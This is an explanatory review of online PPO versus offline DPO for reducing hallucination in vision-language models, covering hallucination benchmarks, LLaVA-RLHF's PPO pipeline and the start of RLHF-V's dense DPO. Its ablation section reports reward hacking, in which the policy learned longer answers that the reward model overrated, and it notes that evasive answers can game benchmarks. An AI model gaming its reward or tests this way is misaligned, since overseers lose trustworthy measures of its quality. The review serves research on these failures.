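# Online reinforcement learning versus offline preference optimization for reducing hallucination in vision-language models

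## The shared objective and the ways of optimizing it

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its answers often include claims that the image does not support, which researchers call hallucination. Since 2023 they have tried to reduce it with preference labels, which are judgements by a person or a stronger model that one answer to a question about an image is better than another. Two families of training methods use these labels. Online methods, of which proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the best known, sample new answers from the model during training and score them. Offline methods, chiefly direct preference optimization (DPO), learn from a set of answer pairs fixed before training starts. In theory both families have the same objective, but researchers disagree about how close each comes to achieving it with limited labels and computing.

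### What hallucination looks like, and why fine-tuning leaves it in place

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) examines why captioning systems mention objects that are not in the picture. In one example, a caption wrongly put a fork beside a plate of broccoli. The paper compares this error with the predictions of two simpler models. The first, which predicts objects from the picture alone, listed bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The second, which predicts the next word from the preceding words alone, ranked "fork" first. Captioning systems that hallucinated more also tended to make errors like this one, which follow from the words that usually go together.

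Current models write whole paragraphs, and their mistakes aren't limited to objects. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle. It answered that the rider was a woman, but the motorcycle was parked and nobody was on it. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct the wrong passages in a model's answers to 1,400 prompts. The answers averaged about 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5%, attributes such as color for 10.0% and actions for 5.3%, with the rest miscellaneous. A measure that counts only object errors would therefore miss more than half of the errors these annotators corrected.

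Developers usually teach a vision-language model to converse by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers word by word. The model hallucinates partly because the examples themselves contain hallucinations. For instance, the text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's 150,000 training dialogues from captions and object locations, without access to the images. Yu and colleagues point out that random cropping, which many training pipelines use to increase image variety, can also introduce hallucinations by removing an object that the accompanying text still mentions.

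Training on error-free examples would not eliminate hallucination. The person or model writing an example answer has no information about what the model in training can detect in the image. If the answer names a detail too small for the model's image encoder to resolve, imitation trains the model to state details it has no evidence for. Sun and colleagues regard this as a fundamental cause of hallucination. Imitation also provides no negative feedback, since no example marks a statement as wrong.

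The evidence for that last point is only suggestive. Sun and colleagues used a scoring model to discard 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's training data and fine-tuned again on the rest, and results on two hallucination benchmarks hardly changed. They attribute this to the lack of negative feedback, but acknowledge that their scoring model may have been too weak to pick out the bad examples. Better examples do help somewhat, since adding human-annotated questions and captions to the training data raised a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA from 76.0 to 82.7 on POPE, a yes/no test of whether objects are present.

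### Reward, minus the cost of moving away

Write *x* for an image together with a prompt, and *y* for an answer. The policy π is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to *x*. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. A reward *r*(*x*, *y*) gives each answer a score. Both families then look for the policy that maximizes, on average over prompts,

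$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big(r(x,y)\big)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those same answers. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) takes this objective from earlier work on text models, and Sun and colleagues use it with an image added to the input.

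The penalty is there because *r* is an estimate, reliable only for answers similar to those already labeled, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. It also preserves some variety in the answers. The reward's omissions also matter. In an old captioning study, Rohrbach and colleagues compared models trained in the ordinary way with the same models trained by reinforcement learning to maximize CIDEr, a score of similarity to human captions. One model's CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2, while the share of its captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. They suggest that CIDEr does not penalize made-up objects enough.

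Preference training therefore takes its reward from labels. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer *y*₁ to *y*₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To fit a reward model, one typically takes the fine-tuned model, adds a layer that outputs a single number, and minimizes the following loss over labelled pairs, where *y_w* is the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one:

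$$L_{\mathrm{RM}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given prompt changes nothing in this loss. DPO depends on that fact.

### From the objective to DPO

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, the two terms combine into one average, of *r* − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of log(π/π_ref) − *r*/β. The reward then moves inside the logarithm, which leaves

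$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}.$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let *Z*(*x*) be its sum over all possible answers and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π‖π\*) − log *Z*(*x*). *Z* does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is π\*, the reference distribution with each answer reweighted by exp(*r*/β).

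Suppose the reference model gives 60% probability to a description with the imaginary bench, which has a reward of 0, and 40% to one without it, which has a reward of 1. With β = 1, the correct description's probability is multiplied by 2.72 and ends at 64% after the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%. With β = 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the correct description ends above 99.9%. Because the multiplier acts on the reference model's probability, a correct description that started at one in a billion would remain very rare even with β = 0.1.

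Nobody can compute π\* directly, because *Z* is a sum over every possible answer. PPO approaches it by trial, sampling answers and making the better ones more likely. DPO rearranges the formula instead. Solved for the reward, it reads

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the *Z* terms cancel. Putting the trainable policy π in place of π\* gives the DPO loss:

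$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

This is the reward-model loss with β log(π/π_ref) as the reward. One training run on labelled pairs replaces both stages, with no separate reward model and no sampling. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighting each pair by how wrongly the implied reward currently ranks it. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has a weight of one half. A pair's weight falls as the policy learns to rank it correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the weighting, the model degenerated into repeating a single word.

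DPO is equivalent to the original objective only at the optimum, and the proof assumes that the reference model gives every answer some probability. During training, PPO estimates its averages from answers the current policy generates, while the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of answers in the data set. That loss can fall because the preferred answer became more likely or because the rejected one became less likely, and it does not determine which answers gain the probability that the rejected one loses. How much DPO reduces hallucination may therefore depend heavily on which answers are in the pairs.

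### Three choices behind two words

"Online" and "offline" run together three choices that a developer can make separately.

One difference is who wrote the answers. In the original outline of DPO, the reference model writes both answers in each pair, and a judge then labels them. Such answers are on-policy, meaning that the model being trained would be likely to produce them. An off-policy answer is one it would almost never produce. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, documents that multimodal practice has often departed from this outline. Among the public datasets it lists, VLFeedback has 80,000 items with answers from 12 different models. POVID uses 17,000 answers from LLaVA's fine-tuning data as the preferred ones and has GPT-4V insert mistakes to create the rejected ones. RLHF-V pairs a model's answer with a human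 correction of it. A developer who uses any of these datasets to train a different model is therefore training it mostly on text written by other models or by people.

The second choice is when to sample the answers. Even answers sampled from the model itself become less representative of it as training changes it, and Amirloo and colleagues count this drift among the disadvantages of offline training. An iterative method limits the drift by repeatedly sampling a batch of pairs from the latest policy and training offline on them. An online method samples throughout training.

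The third is the update rule. PPO samples answers during training, called rollouts, and makes each one more or less likely depending on whether it scored better than a second network, the value model, had predicted. The DPO loss compares two answers, which need not come from old data. In online DPO, the current policy writes two answers, a judge picks one, and the DPO loss is applied to that pair.

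| Method | Who writes the answers | When | Update rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The current policy | Throughout training | Reward compared with the value model's prediction |
| DPO | Anyone: the starting model, other models, people | Once, before training | DPO loss |
| Iterative DPO | The latest policy | Once per round | DPO loss |
| Online DPO | The current policy | Throughout training | DPO loss |

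GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no value model, belongs in PPO's row. An experiment that compares PPO with DPO on downloaded pairs changes all three columns at once, so it cannot show which one caused a difference in the results. Comparing online DPO with ordinary DPO keeps the update rule the same. Comparing PPO with online DPO keeps the first two columns the same, though the source of the judgement may differ. PPO normally relies on a trained reward model, whereas Amirloo and colleagues used a larger vision-language model as the judge for online DPO.

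### How researchers count hallucinations

The evidence comes from a handful of benchmarks, all with known faults. *Measuring the Measurers* (2024) applied standard checks from psychological testing, such as whether a repeated test gives the same result, and found reliability and validity problems in existing hallucination benchmarks.

**CHAIR** is the oldest metric in common use. Rohrbach and colleagues built it on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs annotated for 80 kinds of object. A program picks the object words out of a caption, maps synonyms ("player" becomes "person"), and checks them against the annotations and human-written captions for the same image. CHAIR_i is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and CHAIR_s is the share of captions that mention at least one such object. Lower is better for both. CHAIR does not count an invented cloud or lamp, because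 neither is among the 80 kinds.

CHAIR_s also depends on how much the model writes. The one-sentence captions of 2018 contained a hallucinated object in 7.4% to 17.7% of cases, but that range is a poor guide to models that write paragraphs. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses the measure, but asks models to describe the image in detail and limits them to 512 tokens (word fragments). Figures obtained with other prompts or limits are not comparable with its results.

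**Object HalBench**, in Yu and colleagues' version, applies the same idea to detailed descriptions and uses eight different prompts to make the results more stable. It reports a response rate (the share of descriptions with any hallucinated object) and a mention rate (the share of object mentions that are hallucinated). Lower is better for both. The original LLaVA had a response rate of 63.0%. Amirloo and colleagues examined CHAIR and Object HalBench and judged both significantly noisy. Whether a model seemed to improve depended strongly on which kinds of hallucination the benchmark could detect. They also objected to reporting these rates alone, because a model can lower them by writing short, unhelpful descriptions. They add coverage, which they call recall and define as the share of objects in the image that an answer mentions.

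**AMBER**, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), measures coverage as well as hallucination. It has 1,004 images annotated for 337 kinds of object. Its hallucination rate, Hal, is the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object (lower is better), and Cover measures coverage (higher is better). It also includes a version of CHAIR, and Cog, the share of mentioned objects that annotators had marked in advance as absent but easy to imagine in that scene. When Wang and colleagues cut descriptions off at different lengths, both Hal and Cover were higher for longer text. The two metrics can rank models in opposite orders. Qwen-VL had a lower Hal than GPT-4V (23.6% against 30.7%), but it also mentioned fewer of the objects (49.4% against 67.1%).

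Most of AMBER's faults come from its word matching. It can count the color "orange" as a fruit, and the "water" in "water bottle" as a hallucination. It also discards nouns outside its object list before scoring, so it misses some hallucinations. It tests attributes and relations only in a separate yes/no part.

**MMHal-Bench** covers more kinds of error. Sun and colleagues wrote 96 questions on topics such as attributes, counts, spatial relations and absent objects, choosing ones on which a LLaVA model hallucinated. GPT-4 scores each answer (higher is better), and the scores are used to calculate a hallucination rate (lower is better). This judge receives only text: the question, the answer, a list of objects in the image and a reference answer written by a person. When Sun and colleagues checked the judge, it agreed with people in 94% of cases on whether two models' answers contained hallucinations.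 But Yu and colleagues found that it could not reliably detect hallucinations because the reference texts are incomplete, so they had people detect them instead. Amirloo and colleagues disagreed with its score in 21 of 96 cases when they compared two models. The judge can count a correct detail as a hallucination if the reference omits it, and it misses some real hallucinations. Amirloo and colleagues later used a variant, MMHal-Bench-V, whose judge also receives the image.

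Short or evasive answers can also score well on MMHal-Bench, as its makers acknowledge. Because the benchmark has 96 questions, a hallucination rate near 50% has a sampling error of about ten percentage points either way, which is wider than many of the differences researchers report.

**POPE** tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in an image. The common version has 500 COCO images with six yes-or-no questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects come in three sets: random objects, frequent objects, and objects that often appear with those in the image. The main score is F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects the model confirms. Higher is better.

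POPE's answer key is unreliable. Amirloo and colleagues noticed that their models' scores stayed between 86% and 88% even when other results improved. They checked 100 of the supposed errors and found the official answer wrong or disputable in about 20. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) gives examples, including a plate labelled as a bowl and a computer monitor labelled as a TV. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) re-annotated all 500 images. They found that 9.3% of the official "yes" answers were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. With the corrected key, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth among 17 models.

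Even with a perfect answer key, POPE would not measure hallucination in descriptions. Sun and colleagues found that a model's yes/no answers sometimes disagree with the detailed description it writes, and Yu and colleagues left yes/no tests out of their evaluation for much the same reason. If a training method improves results on POPE but not on the descriptive measures, that is weak evidence that it has reduced hallucination in ordinary use.

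## The first PPO run: LLaVA-RLHF

In 2023 Sun and colleagues used PPO to train LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first vision-language model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. GPT-4 rated its answers much more helpful than those of the model it started from. But on the paper's own benchmark, it hallucinated about as often as before.

### From 10,000 comparisons to four models

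The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues set aside 60,000 of LLaVA's training dialogues for later stages. They fine-tuned on the other 98,000, plus 122,000 examples converted from human-annotated datasets of yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and captions. The resulting model, LLaVA-SFT+, comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B).

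For 10,000 of the reserved dialogues, the supervised model then wrote new versions of the last answer, and crowdworkers compared them in pairs. The comparisons cost about $3,000 in total, or 30 cents each. Workers were told to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to judge helpfulness only if the two were equal in hallucinations. Each comparison produced a label showing which answer was better, but not where the error was. Some labels may also be unreliable. In one of the worked examples for crowdworkers that the paper reprints, the answer labeled as better is the one described as wrong in the accompanying explanation.

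Sun and colleagues then fitted a reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model started as a copy of the supervised model and computes its score from the internal representation of the answer's last token.

PPO needs four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The value model started as a copy of the reward model. Both sizes of LLaVA-RLHF used a 13B reward model, so even the 7B policy needed a 13B value model. To fit all four models on one GPU, Sun and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, here of rank 64. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that means training about 0.5 million numbers instead of 16.8 million.

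The training prompts were 50,000 questions from the reserved dialogues, 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 10,000 yes/no questions. The prompts included only the first question from each dialogue, because later questions build on GPT-4's earlier answers, which might contain hallucinations. Training made four passes over the prompts, in about 500 PPO steps of 512 answers each.

### What happens in one PPO step

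Each step begins with rollouts, in which the current policy generates an answer to each prompt in the batch. The program stores the probability that the policy assigned to every token. π_old denotes this snapshot of the policy, *y_t* the *t*-th token and *y_T* the last token.

The program then assigns each token a reward. The reward model scores only the complete answer, so its score goes to the last token. The KL penalty applies to every token:

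$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\;+\;\begin{cases}r(x,y)&\text{if }t=T\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) gives an example from a text-summarization run in which the reward model's score of 4.50 appears at the final token and all the other tokens carry only their KL penalties. LLaVA-RLHF kept the KL coefficient β constant at 0.1. If the policy gives a token a probability of 60% where the reference model gives 30%, the penalty for that token is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. Fifty such tokens lower the total reward by about 3.5 points.

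The third part of the step is the advantage, an estimate of how much better things went than the value model predicted. Let *V_t* be the value model's prediction of the reward still to come, given the prompt and the tokens before *y_t*. The standard estimate adds up the surprises from that token onward:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t .$$

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls the weight given to later surprises. LLaVA-RLHF used λ = 1, which makes the intermediate predictions cancel, so the advantage is the total reward from token *t* onward minus *V_t*.

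Suppose the policy describes a park and adds a bench that is not there. The value model predicts a reward of 2 until the word "bench", then lowers its prediction to 1, and the finished answer scores 1. Ignoring the KL penalties, every token up to and including "bench" has an advantage of −1, and every token after it has an advantage of 0. The correct words before "bench" are also penalized in this rollout, but in other rollouts they lead to good answers, so over many samples the penalty concentrates on "bench". If the value model does not lower its prediction at "bench", the correct sentences that follow also get an advantage of −1. If the reward model does not detect the error, training does not discourage the policy from adding the bench.

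Finally, PPO updates the policy to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. For each token it maximizes

$$\min\Big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\Big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Clipping removes the incentive for large changes to the policy in one step. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, raising the probability of a good token stops improving the objective once the token is 20% more likely than when the policy sampled it. The KL penalty limits the policy's drift over the whole run. The value model learns at the same time, by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed.

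### Starting the value model from the reward model

The reward model has learned to score finished answers, while the value model must predict the final reward from an unfinished one. Copying one into the other may seem natural because both read an image and text and output one number, but it ignores this difference.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, show how this can go wrong in text-only models that write long solutions to mathematics problems. A reward model tends to give incomplete text a low score. When used as a value model, it therefore starts with predictions that are too low and rise as the answer gets longer. PPO treats each rise as a better result than expected, and the rises add up to inflated advantages for early tokens. In their runs, the policy's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They also found that the usual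 setting of λ = 0.95 weakens the final reward as it is passed back to early tokens, leaving only 0.6% of it a hundred tokens before the end. When they trained the value model on sampled answers before starting PPO and used λ = 1 for its targets, accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from 5.6% to 49.0%.

LLaVA-RLHF was probably much less exposed to these problems. With λ = 1, the final reward reaches every token at full strength, and the value model's prediction enters the advantage only as *V_t*, which does not depend on the token the policy chooses next. A bad prediction therefore makes the updates noisier but should not change their average direction. The policy's answers grew longer under plain PPO, the opposite of what Yuan and colleagues saw. An earlier text-only comparison, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), found that starting the value model from the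 reward model or from the supervised model affected stability early in training, but PPO converged to similar results either way.

### What a reward model inherits

The starting point of the reward model probably matters more. A label that picks one of two answers carries at most one bit of information, and 10,000 bits are far too few to teach a language model to read images. A copy of the supervised model can already read images and needs to learn only which answers people prefer. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) relied even more heavily on the starting model's abilities in a later PPO run, described in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*. They built their reward model on their supervised model and froze the image encoder and the layers connecting it to the language model, so the preference data trained only the language model and the scoring layer. They also initialized their value model from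 the reward model.

But the copy also inherits the original's mistakes. If the image encoder represents a bag and a small dog too similarly, the policy may write "dog", and a reward model with the same encoder has little information with which to detect the error. Both models may also have learned to associate plates with forks, so the policy may mention a fork that isn't in the image and the reward model may accept it. In preliminary runs, Sun and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes failed to detect the policy's hallucinations, which they attributed to the supervised model's poor link between images and text.

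The LLaVA-RLHF team considered collecting fresh labels as the policy changed, but judged this too expensive. Instead, they gave the reward model five human-written captions for each COCO photograph and annotators' written explanations of the answers to the multiple-choice questions. The reward model had this text both while learning from the 10,000 comparisons and while scoring rollouts. The policy never received it, so the finished model needs no captions. They called the method Fact-RLHF.

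Fact-RLHF also includes rewards computed by simple rules. A correct answer to a yes/no or multiple-choice question earned 2 points, and an incomplete answer lost 8. Answers also lost about 1.1 points per additional 100 tokens on general questions and 4.5 points on requests for a detailed description. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 4.5 points means a 99% preference for the higher-scoring answer, so the length penalty on descriptions could easily outweigh the reward model's score. The length rule favored longer answers only on complex reasoning questions, and only slightly.

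### The ablation

Sun and colleagues tested these choices with a 7B policy. The table below includes LLaVA-Bench, a general conversation test in which GPT-4 rates the model's answers relative to those of text-only GPT-4. A score of 100 means equal ratings.

| Training of the 7B policy | Reward model | MMHal-Bench score | LLaVA-Bench | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | none | 1.8 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
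| Plain PPO | 7B | 1.8 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| Plain PPO | 13B | 1.8 | 93.4 | 82.7 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 2.1 | 94.1 | 81.5 |

Plain PPO did not raise the MMHal-Bench score. Replacing the 7B reward model with a 13B one added 5.6 points on LLaVA-Bench but none on MMHal-Bench. The larger reward model, which also received higher-resolution images, was evidently better for training the policy to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly. Sun and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on hallucination to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving in the intended way. Their policy learned to write longer answers, which the reward model overrated and which leave more room for hallucination.

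Fact-RLHF was the only variant that raised the MMHal-Bench score, by 0.3 points. This is consistent with the reward model lacking information rather than size. But the ablation never adds the captions without the rule-based rewards, and because excessive length was the diagnosed problem, the length penalty could explain some of the gain.

Zang and colleagues met the same problem with length. They removed training pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one, so that the reward model would not learn to favor length over quality. When they kept those pairs, the PPO-trained model scored higher on open-ended benchmarks, because the models that grade those benchmarks also favor long answers. A higher score on a test like LLaVA-Bench can therefore come partly from a length bias shared by the reward model and the grader.

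### Newer evidence on inherited blind spots

Later experiments confirm that reward models inherit a good deal from the model they start from, though the clearest demonstration involves only text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma language models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based reward model ranked variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one ranked variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The difference was already present in the original language models' probabilities, and it was surprisingly durable when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data.

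*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used one recipe to train reward models from several vision-language models. On a benchmark of multimodal answer pairs, the reward model built on the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL chose the better answer 91.8% of the time, against 83.7% for the one built on the 8B version of InternVL3. Within the InternVL3 family, going from 2B to 8B added less than a point. This agrees with the LLaVA-RLHF ablation, in which a larger reward model from the same family did not help with hallucination. A Qwen-based and an InternVL-based reward model seem to have made some different mistakes, since averaging their scores gave 82.6% across three multimodal benchmarks, compared with 81.0% and 78.1% for the two separately.

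A reward model can detect errors that its parent model fails to avoid. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear scoring layer on the internal representations of a frozen Qwen3-VL. The training pairs were web captions and altered copies, for example with a red fence changed to blue. They tested the scoring layer on pairs of answers that differ in hallucination. Choosing the answer to which the 8B model assigned the higher probability was right 55.4% of the time, barely better than chance. The scoring layer on the same frozen model was right 76.5% of the time, so the model's representations contained evidence about hallucinations that its output probabilities did not reflect. This evidence was easier to extract from a middle layer than from the last one, which LLaVA-RLHF's reward model uses to compute its score.

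However, the scoring layer's good performance on a benchmark did not carry over to the policy's own answers. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-VL write 16 captions per image and used the layer to choose one. The chosen captions contained hallucinated objects about as often as the model's ordinary output, although a perfect selector would have cut the rate to 6–9%. They then retrained the layer on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own answers, which automatic checks had marked as right or wrong. Retraining cut the rate by 5.1 percentage points, even though the layer then did worse on the benchmark. The result is weaker because CHAIR was used both to label the captions and to measure the improvement.

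By that standard, LLaVA-RLHF started with suitable labels, since its crowdworkers compared the supervised model's own answers. Those labels would have become less relevant as PPO changed the policy, particularly once the policy began writing longer answers.

In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started the reward model and the policy from the same model, Qwen2.5-VL, but took the labels from a stronger one, Gemini-2.5-Pro. Gemini checked answers written by an open vision-language model and marked the phrases that the image did not support. The reward model learned to list such phrases, and reinforcement learning then gave those tokens less credit than the rest of the answer. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised a 3B policy's scores by about 4 points on tests of finding small objects in large images and about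 1 point on other perception-heavy questions. These are question-answering tests, so they provide little direct evidence about hallucination in descriptions. Still, the result suggests that a reward model and policy can share a starting model if the labels contain information that model lacks. The captions in Fact-RLHF were also meant to supply such information.

### The score rose but the hallucination rate did not

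The MMHal-Bench score reflects both hallucination and informativeness. GPT-4 gives an answer 3 to 6 points if it contains no hallucination and 0 to 2 points if it does, with more informative answers scoring higher within each range. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that score below 3. The paper reports both figures for each stage of training.

| Model | Score, 7B | Hallucination rate, 7B | Score, 13B | Hallucination rate, 13B |
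|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 1.55 | 76% | 1.11 | 84% |
| LLaVA-SFT+ | 1.76 | 67% | 2.43 | 55% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 2.05 | 68% | 2.53 | 57% |

PPO with Fact-RLHF raised the score at both sizes, but the hallucination rate went up by one percentage point at 7B and two at 13B. With 96 questions, that is a difference of one or two answers, which is too small to show that PPO made hallucination worse. Since the rate did not fall, the higher scores came from more informative answers rather than fewer answers with hallucinations. An answer with one false claim counts the same as an answer with five, so PPO may have reduced the number of errors per answer without affecting this rate.

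Compared with the original LLaVA, the hallucination rate fell by 9 points at 7B and 29 points at 13B, and the whole drop came with the better supervised data, before PPO. At 7B, however, more than half of the rise in the MMHal-Bench score came with PPO. The paper's abstract reports a 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench over other models, but that figure reflects the whole pipeline, not just the reinforcement learning.

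PPO seems to have made the model somewhat more cautious. On POPE's balanced yes/no questions, the 7B model's share of "yes" answers fell from 47.1% to 41.8%, and its F1 by about a point. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general visual ability, the 7B model lost 0.7 points and the 13B model gained 2.6.

### A retest in 2025

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested the published LLaVA-RLHF models on newer benchmarks and compared them with LLaVA-1.5, the successor to the original LLaVA.

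| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-RLHF 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | LLaVA-RLHF 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER hallucination rate | 34.7% | 46.6% | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| AMBER coverage | 51.6% | 53.2% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 61% | 71% | 52% | 64% |
| Object HalBench response rate | 55.7% | 58.0% | 51.0% | 44.7% |

At 7B, LLaVA-RLHF was worse on all three measures of hallucination. The 11.9-point gap on AMBER is far too large to be sampling error with 1,004 images. LLaVA-RLHF mentioned slightly more of the objects that were present, as a model that writes longer descriptions would. But a larger share of the objects it mentioned were not in the image (9.7% against 7.7%), so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At 13B, LLaVA-RLHF did worse on AMBER and MMHal-Bench but better on Object HalBench.

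LLaVA-RLHF started from LLaVA-SFT+, although the table in Yang and colleagues' paper lists it beneath LLaVA-1.5 with a plus sign, as if PPO had been applied to that model. LLaVA-SFT+ had about 220,000 supervised examples, compared with 665,000 for LLaVA-1.5, and the 7B version received images of 256 by 256 pixels rather than 336 by 336. The weaker starting model could produce the whole gap between LLaVA-RLHF and LLaVA-1.5 even if PPO had reduced hallucination. The table also gives LLaVA-RLHF's data size as 122,000, which matches the number of human-annotated examples added to its supervised training. Its reward model used 10,000 comparisons, so the table's figure doesn't measure how efficiently PPO uses preference labels.

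The retest by Yang and colleagues is good evidence that LLaVA-RLHF hallucinates more than LLaVA-1.5 in detailed descriptions, at least on AMBER. It cannot show how much of the difference PPO caused, because they did not also test LLaVA-SFT+.

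## DPO on corrected and on self-generated answers: RLHF-V and RLAIF-V

LLaVA-RLHF's crowdworkers recorded which of two answers was better, but not what was wrong with either. Later in 2023, Yu and colleagues introduced RLHF-V, which had annotators correct the errors in answers and trained on the corrections with DPO rather than PPO. It used about 1,400 labels, and training took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs. In 2024, a largely overlapping team introduced RLAIF-V, which used no human annotators. The model writes both answers in each pair, and an open model checks them.

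### What a correction adds

Suppose a photograph shows a woman with a blue umbrella and two dogs. The model writes, "A woman is holding a red umbrella. Two dogs are walking beside her." A second sample reads, "A woman is holding an umbrella. Three dogs are walking beside her." An annotator choosing between them must weigh a wrong color against a wrong count, and annotators may disagree. Their choice gives a label that carries at most one bit. If the first caption wins, DPO favors the whole caption, including the word "red", and the data don't record that the umbrella is blue.

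To correct the first caption, an annotator changes "red" to "blue". This identifies the wrong word, supplies the right one and implies that the other 12 are acceptable. Identifying the wrong word among 13 can by itself convey up to 3.7 bits of information.

The correction also makes a cleaner training pair, with the original caption as the rejected answer and the corrected one as the preferred answer. The words before the color are identical and have the same context, so their terms in the DPO loss cancel exactly. The terms for the words after it nearly cancel, so the loss depends mostly on the contrast between "blue" and "red". Two separately sampled captions also differ in phrasing, length and choice of detail, and the model may learn those differences instead of the factual one.

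Yu and colleagues also gave the corrected words extra weight. Ordinary DPO adds up log(π/π_ref) over all the tokens of an answer. Their version, dense DPO, uses a weighted average:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{t\in U}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\gamma\sum_{t\in C}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right),$$

$$N=|U|+\gamma|C|,\qquad L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,s(x,y_w)-\beta\,s(x,y_l)\big).$$

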